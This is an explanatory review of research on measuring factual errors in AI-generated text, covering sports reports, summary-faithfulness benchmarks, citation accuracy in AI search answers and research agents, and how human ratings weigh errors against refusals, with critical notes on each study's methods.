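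The best fully automatic method, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, generated simple true sentences from the game data. For each sentence in a report, it selected the most similar true ones and had a language model mark the words that conflicted with them. Its recall was 0.78 for wrong numbers, 0.75 for wrong names and 0.51 for wrong words. It checked one sentence at a time, so it could not detect that Thomas appeared to be on the wrong team. None of the automatic methods found any context errors. Only Laval's software found any uncheckable claims, and about four in five of the claims it marked as uncheckable were false alarms.

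Of the 622 errors, 84 went undetected by every automatic method. Only 27 of these were simple, such as crediting Buddy Hield with the 29 points that Eric Gordon had scored. Another 26 involved comparisons between teams, including one team "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". Fourteen were in statements that someone was the "only other" player on a team to reach ten points. To check such a claim, software has to find every player on the team who scored at least ten and check that the report has already mentioned the others. Most of the remaining errors either required data from other games to detect or misdescribed a group of players. Thomson and Reiter expect complex errors to make up a larger share as systems stop making simple ones.

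### What counts as one error

Even with complete statistics, workers can disagree about how many errors a sentence contains. One report on a 2015 game between the Toronto Raptors and the Miami Heat had this description: "The only other Raptor to reach double figures in points was Dwyane Dragic". It went on to give his figures and say that he came off the bench. No such player exists, but the figures resemble those of two real ones:

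| Player | Team | Shots made | Three-pointers | Free throws | Rebounds | Assists | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dwyane Dragic" | Raptors | 9 of 17 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 6 | 5 | 22 |
| Goran Dragić | Heat | 8 of 16 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 2 | 5 | 22 |
| Lou Williams | Raptors | 9 of 18 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 1 | 2 | 29 |

Two workers assumed the sentence was about Dragić and corrected seven errors: his first name, his team, three figures, the word "other" and the claim that he came off the bench. The third assumed it was about Williams and corrected nine: the name, seven figures and "other". Thomson and Reiter counted seven errors because they had told workers to make as few corrections as possible.

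A careful basketball fan could have spotted a problem without looking anything up. A field goal is worth two points, a three-pointer adds one more, and a free throw is worth one, so the report's figures add up to 9 × 2 + 3 + 3 = 24 points instead of 22.

In the first 21 reports, all three workers agreed on 124 of the 184 wrong numbers but only 29 of the 80 wrong words. Whether a word is wrong is sometimes a matter of judgement. For example, people may disagree about whether a player "led" his team if he scored the most points but a teammate did more of everything else. But when Thomson and Reiter looked at cases where one worker had marked nothing, they concluded that the worker had usually just missed the error.

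The method also gives every error the same weight, so five wrong figures in a list of shots count five times as much as one false claim about who won. Thomson and colleagues suggest adding a severity rating, but point out that the size of a mistake is a poor guide to its importance. If a player had nine rebounds, reporting ten could be worse than reporting eight, because ten may give him a "double-double" (reaching ten in two categories). The acceptable number of errors also depends on the subject. Thomson and Reiter suggest a target of 0.1 errors per sports report, but fewer than 0.001 for reports that doctors use to make decisions.

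Few subjects have records as complete as basketball's. Thomson and colleagues tried the same error types, with only small changes, on German basketball reports, baseball reports and descriptions of Wikipedia tables. But they tested too few examples to show whether workers would agree as closely. In Schmidtová and colleagues' study of hotel descriptions, annotators' marks overlapped much less. For technical subjects such as medicine, Thomson and Reiter recommend hiring specialists.

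### Error rates with newer models

Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, used a similar method to check 180 reports by two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The models wrote about 30 games from the 2024–25 season. For each report, they received a log of every play, usually more than 450 per game, in one of three formats, rather than a box score. The researchers found 3,312 errors, or about 18 per report.

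| Format of the game log | Llama errors per 100 words | Qwen errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Table with one row per play | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| JSON, with a label for each detail | 2.2 | 2.1 |

With JSON, a 400-word report still contained about nine errors, or a little over two per 100 words. The reports in the 2020 study had about 6.9 per 100 words, and the human-written ones had roughly 0.5. The comparison is only approximate, because a full log is harder to summarise than a box score and Sundararajan and colleagues also counted unsupported opinions, such as calling a play a "pivotal moment". Some of the benefit of JSON may not come from its layout, because the structured versions also gave players' full names where the original logs gave initials.

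The newer models' mistakes can also be easy to believe. Both models credited LeBron James with baskets that his less famous teammate Knecht had scored. Readers who know basketball might be especially likely to believe this, because James scores so often.

One researcher checked all 180 reports, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, or 90 to 180 hours in total. A second person checked nine of them, and the two agreed on 96% of wrong numbers but only 31% of subjective wording. Another qualified annotator withdrew because the work took too long.

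These rates may not apply to the models of 2026. Some researchers now also use language models to check texts. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* has a model compare each text with its data and label errors as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other, much as Thomson and Reiter's workers did. But models are still unreliable checkers when there is no table of right answers. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) built test cases from the kinds of mistakes that newspapers correct, and GPT-5.4 found the errors with a word-level F1 of only 0.52.

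## Faithful labels on summaries that contain an unsupported sentence

Developers also build software that checks summaries against their sources. They test it on benchmarks, which are standard collections of examples with known answers. Most benchmarks give each summary a single label, faithful or unfaithful. A summary is usually defined as unfaithful if even one sentence lacks support in the source. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue that people often call a summary faithful when most of its sentences are supported, a tendency they call averaging bias.

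### The worst sentence or the average sentence

Suppose an article reports that a city council approved a new library on Tuesday, that it will cost $12 million and that building starts in spring. A model summarises it like this:

> The council approved a new library on Tuesday. It will cost $21 million. Building starts in spring.

Give each sentence a 1 if the article supports it and a 0 if it doesn't. The strict rule takes the minimum of the three labels, and the lenient one takes their mean:

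min(1, 0, 1) = 0

mean(1, 0, 1) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

A rater who must answer yes or no can't give this summary a score of 0.67, and will call it faithful if they accept any summary with at least half of its sentences right.

To find out which rule human labels follow, Zhang and colleagues had five fairly small language models judge every sentence in four benchmarks. They then correlated the minimum and the mean of each model's sentence labels with the benchmark's label for the whole summary. The table shows two of the five models.

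| Benchmark | Texts | Qwen3-32B: minimum | Qwen3-32B: mean | Llama-3.1-8B: minimum | Llama-3.1-8B: mean | Mean won for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 3 of 5 models |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 5 of 5 |

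HaluEval is large enough that its correlations are accurate to about 0.01. On the other three benchmarks, the margin of error is 0.06 to 0.10, which is larger than most of the differences between the minimum and the mean. A small difference doesn't rule out averaging, though. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect judge, the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher than the minimum's when 60% of the labels followed an averaging rule.

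### When the judge makes mistakes

The mean could also outperform the minimum because the models make mistakes. A model that wrongly flags one supported sentence in ten will flag at least one sentence in 27% of flawless three-sentence summaries and 57% of eight-sentence ones. A single false alarm takes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean by less. False alarms were likely because the instructions were to call a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. The models also saw each sentence without the rest of the summary, which would have left the "It" in "It will cost $21 million" ambiguous.

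Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a model could err before its mistakes alone might put the mean ahead. The limit was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and the other two benchmarks had no limit. They then labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark and estimated that the models erred on 10% to 29% of sentences, always below the limit. They write that the margins of error also stay below it, but in their appendix the margins extend past the limit for all five models on AggreFact-CNN and for three models on AggreFact-Other.

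The calculation also assumes that unsupported sentences are scattered at random across summaries. That can't be right for HaluEval, where half of the summaries were deliberately written to be false.

AggreFact-Other has a further problem that makes its unanimous result weak evidence of averaging. Most of its texts are answers to questions, which the sentence-splitting software often broke into fragments. The researchers had to discard 54% of the pieces they sampled, which left 28. Only one of the 25 texts contained both supported and unsupported sentences, and the minimum and mean differ only for such texts. For two of the models, even the maximum, which implausibly counts a text as faithful if a single sentence is supported, matched the human labels better than the mean did.

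### Where the labels came from

Raters can average across a summary only when asked for an overall judgement. According to the appendix, 399 of AggreFact-CNN's labels come from SummEval's 1-to-5 consistency scores, and a summary counts as faithful only if every rater gave it a 5. The other 618 come from collections in which people marked individual sentences, passages or types of error, and a fixed rule turned those marks into one label. In DiverSumm, 180 of the 563 labels began as overall scores. AggreFact-Other draws mainly on judgements of single claims or passages, many made by subject experts.

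*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) labels summaries according to how they were produced, without human ratings. It took 10,000 news articles and treated the summary published with each one as faithful. ChatGPT then wrote a believable but false summary of each article. Human raters labelled only a separate set of 5,000 ChatGPT answers to general questions, so the benchmark with the clearest correlations contains no evidence about how people judge summaries.

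Only 579 of the 22,224 labels, or under 3%, clearly began as an overall score that one or more people gave a summary. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for these labels separately. The raters also ranged from trained crowd workers to specialists, so the study can't show whether crowd workers average more than experts do.

### Checking the summaries that every model flagged

The researchers also looked for mistakes in the labels. They checked up to 25 summaries per benchmark that were labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence.

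| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries flagged by all five models | Summaries checked | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 25 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 6 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 25 | 24 of 27 |

Some of these were serious errors. One summary said Barcelona were six points clear at the top of the league, when the article said they were six games from winning the title. Others were harmless leftovers from web pages, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news". Three of the four examples printed from DiverSumm are such leftovers. A few verdicts look harsh. One HaluEval sentence failed because it attributed an opinion to the CNN journalist Carol Costello in the third person, whereas she had written the article in the first person.

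The audit is small, and the researchers did it themselves. They hid the models' answers, but they labelled only sentences that all five models had flagged, so they knew the answers anyway. Mixing in some unflagged sentences would have been a better test. The audit does establish that some summaries labelled faithful contain unsupported statements, but it can't show how many, because it leaves out any error that even one model did not flag.

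A further experiment, which comes closer to testing how people judge, used TofuEval and MSumBench, two collections in which people labelled each sentence of a summary. Zhang and colleagues had a model split the sentences into single claims, about five per sentence, and the same five models checked each claim. For every model on both collections, the mean of the claim scores matched the human labels better than the minimum did (0.47 against 0.34 for Qwen3-32B on TofuEval). One sentence labelled faithful gave the wrong number for a council resolution, and another described a majority vote as unanimous. But when the researchers checked ten flagged sentences from each collection, they confirmed errors in only four from one and five from the other. With so many false alarms, the minimum could easily have done worse even if the human raters had been strict.

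### Labelling each sentence by type of error

Raters have less room to average over a whole summary when they judge one sentence at a time. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) collected sentence-level judgments of 2,250 news summaries generated by nine models. Three Mechanical Turk workers read each summary with its article and decided whether each sentence was factual. If it wasn't, they chose from seven types of error. The examples below are based on an article about the first Ebola vaccine, which American regulators approved in 2019, five years after an outbreak.

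| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong relation | Regulators rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Wrong person or thing | Regulators approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Wrong circumstance | Regulators approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 |
| Unclear or wrong reference | "They say", when the summary hasn't mentioned who |
| Wrong link | Scientists ran trials first and then sequenced the virus |
| Not in the article | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
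| Meaningless grammar | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

Workers had to complete a tutorial and score over 85% on a test. Pagnoni and colleagues also kept planting altered sentences in the real task and blocked anyone who missed too many. Workers agreed moderately on whether a sentence was factual (a kappa of 0.58), but their majority verdicts agreed closely with an expert's on a sample of 201 (0.86). In a pilot study, workers who scored whole summaries on a Likert scale agreed less.

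By the strict rule, 43% of the summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles contained a factual error, as did 92% of those in XSum, a collection with one-sentence summaries. To test checking software, Pagnoni and colleagues also averaged the sentence labels into a score from 0 to 1, which is suitable for measuring how much of a summary is right. The library summary would count as wrong under the strict rule but score 0.67 when its labels are averaged.

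*LongEval* defines its faithfulness score as an average too. Its raters judged 120 long summaries both as a whole and clause by clause. Different raters' scores for the same summary had a standard deviation of 14.0 points out of 100 when they judged it as a whole and 7.8 when they judged it by clause. Averaging many yes-or-no answers tends to reduce such differences anyway, so the raters may not have become quite as consistent as these figures suggest. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

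Sentence labels also miss some errors. FRANK's workers often overlooked a "they" or "he" that referred to nobody in the summary, despite a warning in the instructions. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that workers filled in the missing name without noticing because they had just read the article. FRANK also didn't count an error that only one of the three workers spotted.

### Errors forgiven or never noticed

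A rater may answer "faithful" because they noticed the library's wrong price but were averaging and decided the summary was good enough, or because they missed the error. We can't tell which from the label alone.

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that raters miss errors. The researchers had GPT and Claude models write 96 summaries of short stories from Reddit, then asked four Mechanical Turk workers and four Upwork workers whether each summary was consistent with its story. A summary passed with either group if at least three of the four said yes. Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries and Upwork workers passed 64%. In the researchers' own labels, 45% of the summaries were consistent according to the paper's text, or 55% according to its tables.

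They then had three Upwork workers label every sentence, and failed a summary if at least two of them marked the same sentence. 63.5% of the summaries passed, almost the same share as before. If the first group had noticed errors but forgiven them, this strict rule should have lowered the pass rate. The comparison is rough because the workers and voting rules were different, but it suggests that the first group hadn't noticed most of the errors it let pass.

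The three workers agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.85), yet they caught only 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries that Subbiah and colleagues eventually identified by combining several methods. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband insults her. The summary had one man do both, and neither the sentence-by-sentence workers nor the researchers caught the error. Another group of workers caught it after GPT-4 suggested possible errors for them to consider. But those workers also accepted some suggested errors that weren't real, so the researchers had to check the results. The researchers took about ten hours to produce their own labels, and they missed 11 unfaithful summaries that the sentence-by-sentence workers had caught.

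Incomplete labels can make checking software look better than it is. Against the Upwork workers' sentence labels, the best automatic method scored 67% accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries, and the researchers scored 69%. Against the combined labels, the method scored 65% and the researchers 86%. The researchers' score is inflated because they helped create the combined labels, but with the Upwork labels alone, the software would have seemed about as good as they were. Zhang and colleagues warn that averaging bias also favours lenient checkers, and that models trained on such labels may inherit the bias.

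### Labels that are too strict

Benchmark labels can also be wrong in the other direction. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 statements with source documents from 14 benchmarks, about half of them labelled as supported. They had four language models check the statements, then personally reviewed 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the label and gave convincing reasons. They concluded that 117 statements (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

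Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, supported statements rose from 47 to 62, while unsupported ones fell from 47 to 21 (12 more were ambiguous). Averaging bias would produce the opposite pattern. The method may have favoured such corrections, since Seo and colleagues reviewed only cases that models had flagged, and a model that misses an error will produce an argument that the statement is supported. Still, human raters do sometimes reject correct statements, as Schmidtová and colleagues found with hotel descriptions.

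Confusing faithfulness with factuality can also make labels too strict. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines automatic labels that are meant to show whether an answer is true but are based on its similarity to a reference answer. Correct details that go beyond the reference are often labelled as hallucinations. When the researchers removed such details from the answers, the share of correct answers wrongly labelled as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

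Even a modest number of wrong labels can change how checkers rank. When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels in their collection and removed the ambiguous statements, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second of nine checkers to fifth.

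## Search answers rated useful and then checked against their sources

Some search tools write an answer and cite web pages to support it. A reader can check each statement against its source, as FRANK's workers did with summaries, but may have to open several pages. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had crowd workers rate how useful an answer seemed and then check its citations. The workers rated usefulness 4.5 out of 5 on average, but the cited pages fully supported only about half of the answers' sentences.

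### Rating first and checking afterwards

Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. Some were old Google searches, such as what the X card means in the game Uno. Others came from Reddit and an Oxford college's entrance exam, and a language model wrote a set of debate questions.

The 34 raters were Mechanical Turk workers who had read a set of guidelines, rated five practice answers and received personal feedback on their mistakes. An answer with citations paid $1 and took about four minutes, in three steps:

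1. The worker read the answer with its citations hidden, then said on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it was fluent and that it was helpful and informative.
2. The worker removed any sentences that needed no source, such as a question to the user. Statements about the outside world had to stay, even "The sky is blue".
3. The worker opened the pages cited for each remaining sentence and judged whether each page supported all, part or none of it. For a sentence with several citations, the worker also judged whether the pages supported all of it together.

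### Recall and precision for four sentences

Precision and recall here measure how well a system cites, whereas earlier they measured how well raters find errors. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a source that their cited pages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence:

citation precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations, and F is the number that support the whole sentence on their own. P is the number that support only part of the sentence, counted only if the cited pages together support all of it and no single page does.

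Here is an invented answer about Lake Baikal that cites four pages, A to D:

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Baikal is the deepest lake in the world, reaching 1,342 metres. | A: it is the deepest lake, at 1,642 metres | No | 0 of 1 |
| Its largest island is Olkhon, which has a summer ferry. | B: Olkhon is the largest island. C: it has a summer ferry | Yes | 2 of 2 |
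| In winter, drivers cross on the ice. | C: drivers cross on the ice in winter. D: nothing about the crossing | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Most travellers come in summer. | No citation | No | None |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. The last sentence lowers recall even if it is true. Both measure faithfulness to the cited pages, and Liu and colleagues stress that they did not test factuality.

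### The answers that seemed most useful

The last column of this table gives BLEU scores between the sentences and the passages workers picked as evidence. A higher score means the sentence copies the passage more closely.

| System | Fluency | Usefulness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% | 30.0 |
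| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% | 28.6 |
| Average | 4.48 | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% | 31.3 |

Workers rated YouChat highest for both fluency and usefulness, but its sources supported only 11% of its sentences. The workers weren't necessarily careless, because they rated the answers before seeing the sources, and many of the unsupported sentences may have been true. Their ratings show that readers can find an answer helpful even when its sources don't support it.

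The systems are hard to compare exactly, because NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the questions and the others answered nearly all of them. When three workers judged the same answers, any two agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence. This figure isn't corrected for chance agreement.

### A correlation over four systems

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between usefulness and citation precision. They think copying explains it, because text copied from a page is nearly always supported by that page but may not answer the question. For example, when Bing Chat was asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately, but the answer was of little use.

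The example is convincing, but the correlation is weak evidence for a general rule. It matches the correlation between the four pairs of averages in the table, so it is based on only four data points, and the usefulness scores differ by only 0.28. Randomly assigning the four precision figures to the systems would give a correlation at least this negative in 2 of the 24 possible arrangements.

The copying explanation also depends heavily on Bing Chat. Across all four systems, the correlation between copying and citation precision is 0.80, but without Bing Chat it falls to −0.41. Perplexity copied least and still had the second-highest precision.

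A correlation between systems can't establish whether the individual answers that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations, as Liu and colleagues claim. Across their 12 question types, average usefulness instead rises with average citation precision, with a correlation of about 0.74, probably because simple factual questions are easier both to answer well and to find sources for. To learn whether poor support makes an answer seem more or less useful, researchers would have to compare overall scores with the errors in the same answers.

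### Volunteers who vote on search answers

The 2023 workers rated usefulness without seeing any citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied people who could see them. Visitors to a public website typed in a question and received two answers with clickable citations, shown side by side, from two anonymous models. They could vote for either answer, call it a tie or say that both were bad. The site collected 12,652 votes on 13 models in seven weeks from March 2025. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact.

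Miroyan and colleagues analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. They added a term for a feature of the answers, such as the number of citations:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + βd))

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' strengths, *d* is the standardised difference between their answers in that feature, and β is the weight voters give the feature. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. If two models are equally strong and *d* is 1, the answer with more citations has about a 55% chance of winning. For length, β was 0.334, which gives the longer answer about a 58% chance under the same conditions. Longer answers have room for more citations, so part of the apparent preference for citations could be a preference for length or wider coverage.

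The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare claims with their cited pages in about 800 conversations to find out whether it mattered that a citation supported its claim. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so an answer gained about as much from either. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

These are correlations, and the sample is much smaller than the full collection. A language model assigned the labels, though experts checked some of them. The "irrelevant" label covered some near misses, such as claims that differed slightly from the page, which even a careful reader might have accepted. The votes still carry some information, since in a sample of 100, experts chose the same answer as the voter 68% of the time when ties were left out, compared with 50% for guessing.

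*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people saw chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though sceptical people may simply be more likely to check.

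Search Arena's voters had one advantage over the paid workers, because they had asked the questions themselves and knew what they wanted. But they could vote without opening a single page, and nobody paid them for the time that checking takes. Liu and colleagues' workers could not finish a task until they had judged every citation. The workers' own results suggest that this requirement mattered more than who they were, since the people who gave the generous first ratings went on to find the unsupported sentences. (Public leaderboards built from votes can adjust for such preferences, and the gaps between Search Arena's models narrowed when Miroyan and colleagues allowed for length, citation count and type of source.)

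### Citation support in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 figures describe early systems, whose most widely seen successor is Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 overviews from trending searches in March and April 2026 and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in the pages, 2.7% contradicted them, and on 1.4% the pages conflicted with one another. According to one overview, the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the source it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

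The figure was much lower for health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected overviews for about 3,500 health questions in September 2026. HallOumi, a model trained to check claims against documents, found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. One overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which did not appear in any of its sources. HallOumi was stricter than human checkers on a sample of 100 statements, so the researchers adjusted the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%.

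Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, have similar problems. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, 11 of them leading commercial models.

| Study | Systems | Checker | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search tools, 2023 | Trained crowd workers | 74.5% of citations |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, trending searches | Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.0% of claims |
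| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, health questions | HallOumi | 47.1% of cited statements (56.7% adjusted) |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models as research agents | A language model | 39–77% of cited claims |

These figures don't form a trend, because the studies counted different things. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the overview cited and included claims that the pages supported only loosely. Agnoli and colleagues' questions averaged 44 words and were often complicated. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. They also judged each page separately, so two pages that each supported half of a sentence would probably both have failed.

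Agnoli and colleagues also found 4,996 factual statements with no citation. If these are counted as unsupported, as they are in citation recall, the adjusted share falls to about 40%, excluding statements whose pages the researchers could not read. This figure is below the 2023 average of 51.5%, but it comes from harder questions.

Among the commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested, at least 94% of links worked and 81% to 96% led to a page on the right topic. Earlier tools had less reliable links, and some invented them, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*. A reader who clicks on a citation today and glances at the page will therefore usually be reassured, even if the page doesn't contain the cited figure or date. On the stricter test of whether the page contains such details, Claude Opus 4.5 did best,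 at 77%, while GPT-5.4 managed 48%. GPT-5 Mini produced the most citations and had the lowest accuracy of the 11 models, at 39%.

The problem got worse when models were allowed to search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that checked out fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, the only two models they tested this way.

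Some systems score higher on other benchmarks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a 2026 test in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

Good citations don't guarantee a good answer either. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the health overviews against criteria written by physicians, and the scores barely correlated (0.01) with how well the sources supported the statements. Overviews with no sources scored about the same as the rest. The researchers suggest that the model that writes the overviews may answer from its training and look for matching pages afterwards.

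Few readers are likely to discover any of this, because people rarely check an overview against its sources, according to research cited by Agnoli and colleagues. Checking also takes longer when an answer cites more sources. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), ChatGPT's answers on politics, health and the environment cited an average of 14.7 sources, which would take a reader about 15 minutes to check at a minute per page.

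## Overall quality scores compared with separate error judgements

Measuring how much a false statement lowers an answer's overall score requires both a score and a list of errors for the same answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo collected these from two separate groups of Prolific workers in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), and found that factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals to answer did.

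### Ten error types and one score

The study's 900 outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written texts for the same prompts. Workers saw two outputs for the same prompt at a time. One group scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important, imagining how happy they would be with it as users.

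The other group marked which of ten faults, if any, each output had. Four were content errors: false facts, inconsistency with the request (such as a summary that changes a figure in the article), self-contradiction and irrelevance. The others were bad grammar or spelling, repetition, the wrong format or length, harmful content, refusing a reasonable request, and overstepping a chatbot's role, for example by offering to make a phone call.

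Hosking and colleagues told this group to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, which the Scarecrow workers weren't allowed to do. But Hosking's workers earned 60 pence a pair and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the prompt, which could be a whole news article, read both outputs, and check each output for every type of error. Thomson and Reiter's workers spent 20 to 30 minutes on a single basketball report.

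### How much each error lowered the score

Hosking and colleagues used a Lasso regression to estimate how many points each type of error took off the overall score. The method looks for a starting score *b* and a weight *w* for each error type that together predict the real scores as well as possible:

predicted score = *b* − *w*₁*x*₁ − *w*₂*x*₂ − … − *w*₁₀*x*₁₀

Each *x* is 1 if workers marked that error and 0 if they didn't. If *b* were 4 and refusals had a weight of 1.5, the predicted score for a refusal with no other faults would be 2.5. Unlike an ordinary regression, a Lasso penalises the total size of the weights, so an error type that barely improves the predictions gets a weight of exactly zero.

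Refusals had the largest weight in the overall quality score. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request also lowered the score, but by much less. Four error types, including bad grammar and harmful content, had no weight.

The penalty affects rare errors most. In the usual version of the method, with the penalty strength Hosking and colleagues chose, it lowers an error's weight by roughly 0.01 / (*p*(1 − *p*)) points, where *p* is the share of outputs with that error. Workers marked refusals in 1.9% of outputs and factual errors in 6.0%, so the weight would fall by about 0.54 points for refusals and about 0.18 for factual errors. The penalty therefore can't explain why refusals had more weight than factual errors. But it could explain why bad grammar had no weight, because an error in 1% of outputs would have to lower the score by more than a point to get any. Nearly all the outputs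 were grammatical, so this experiment can't show whether workers cared more about grammar than about truth.

### Answers to a different question

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that the same model had written for a different prompt. For example, a request to summarise an article about a company merger might be paired with a correct recipe for sloe gin. Workers rated the misplaced output below the other one in the pair over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying some attention.

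Crowd workers rightly marked outputs shown under the wrong request as irrelevant and inconsistent with it. But they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although the wrong request doesn't make a recipe false. The instructions had told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers' first impressions of the whole output influenced their answers about particular errors.

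*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) calls this a halo effect. It may also explain why the crowd workers gave summaries similar scores for language and content. But in those studies, a badly written summary could also have been inaccurate. The misplaced outputs are better evidence because they came from the same models as the other outputs, so they should have been about as accurate on average.

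Some workers may have misunderstood the questions, taking "contradicts itself" to mean "contradicts the request". Either way, marks for repetition, refusal and formatting hardly changed, probably because a worker can see these faults at a glance. Workers seem more likely to rely on a general impression when a fault is hard to check.

Carry-over from one score to another also seems to vary between tasks. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compared human scores for different criteria in six kinds of text generation, and most of the correlations were below 0.5. The correlations were higher between fluency and adequacy in translation (0.69) and between how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot was (0.76). An interesting conversation is usually more enjoyable, so a high correlation doesn't prove that one score influenced the other.

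One precaution is to hide information that raters don't need. In a competition to generate text from structured data, described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), crowd workers saw the data when they judged a text's quality but not when they judged its naturalness. This kept them from lowering a text's naturalness score for leaving out some of the data. The organisers also collected the two ratings separately to reduce the correlation between them.

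### Factual errors the workers missed

In a second experiment with 1,500 new outputs, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs themselves. The table compares their results with the workers' for outputs written without special instructions about style, excluding refusals.

| Error type | Workers found it in | Researchers found it in |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Inconsistent with the request | 5.0% | 15.2% |
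| Irrelevant | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Repetitive | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Self-contradictory | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Wrong format or length | 3.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers found nearly five times as many outputs with factual errors as the workers did. Their percentages correspond to only about 59 outputs, 12 of them with a factual error, so the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 32%. Even 12% is almost three times the workers' figure. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels may not be strictly unbiased.

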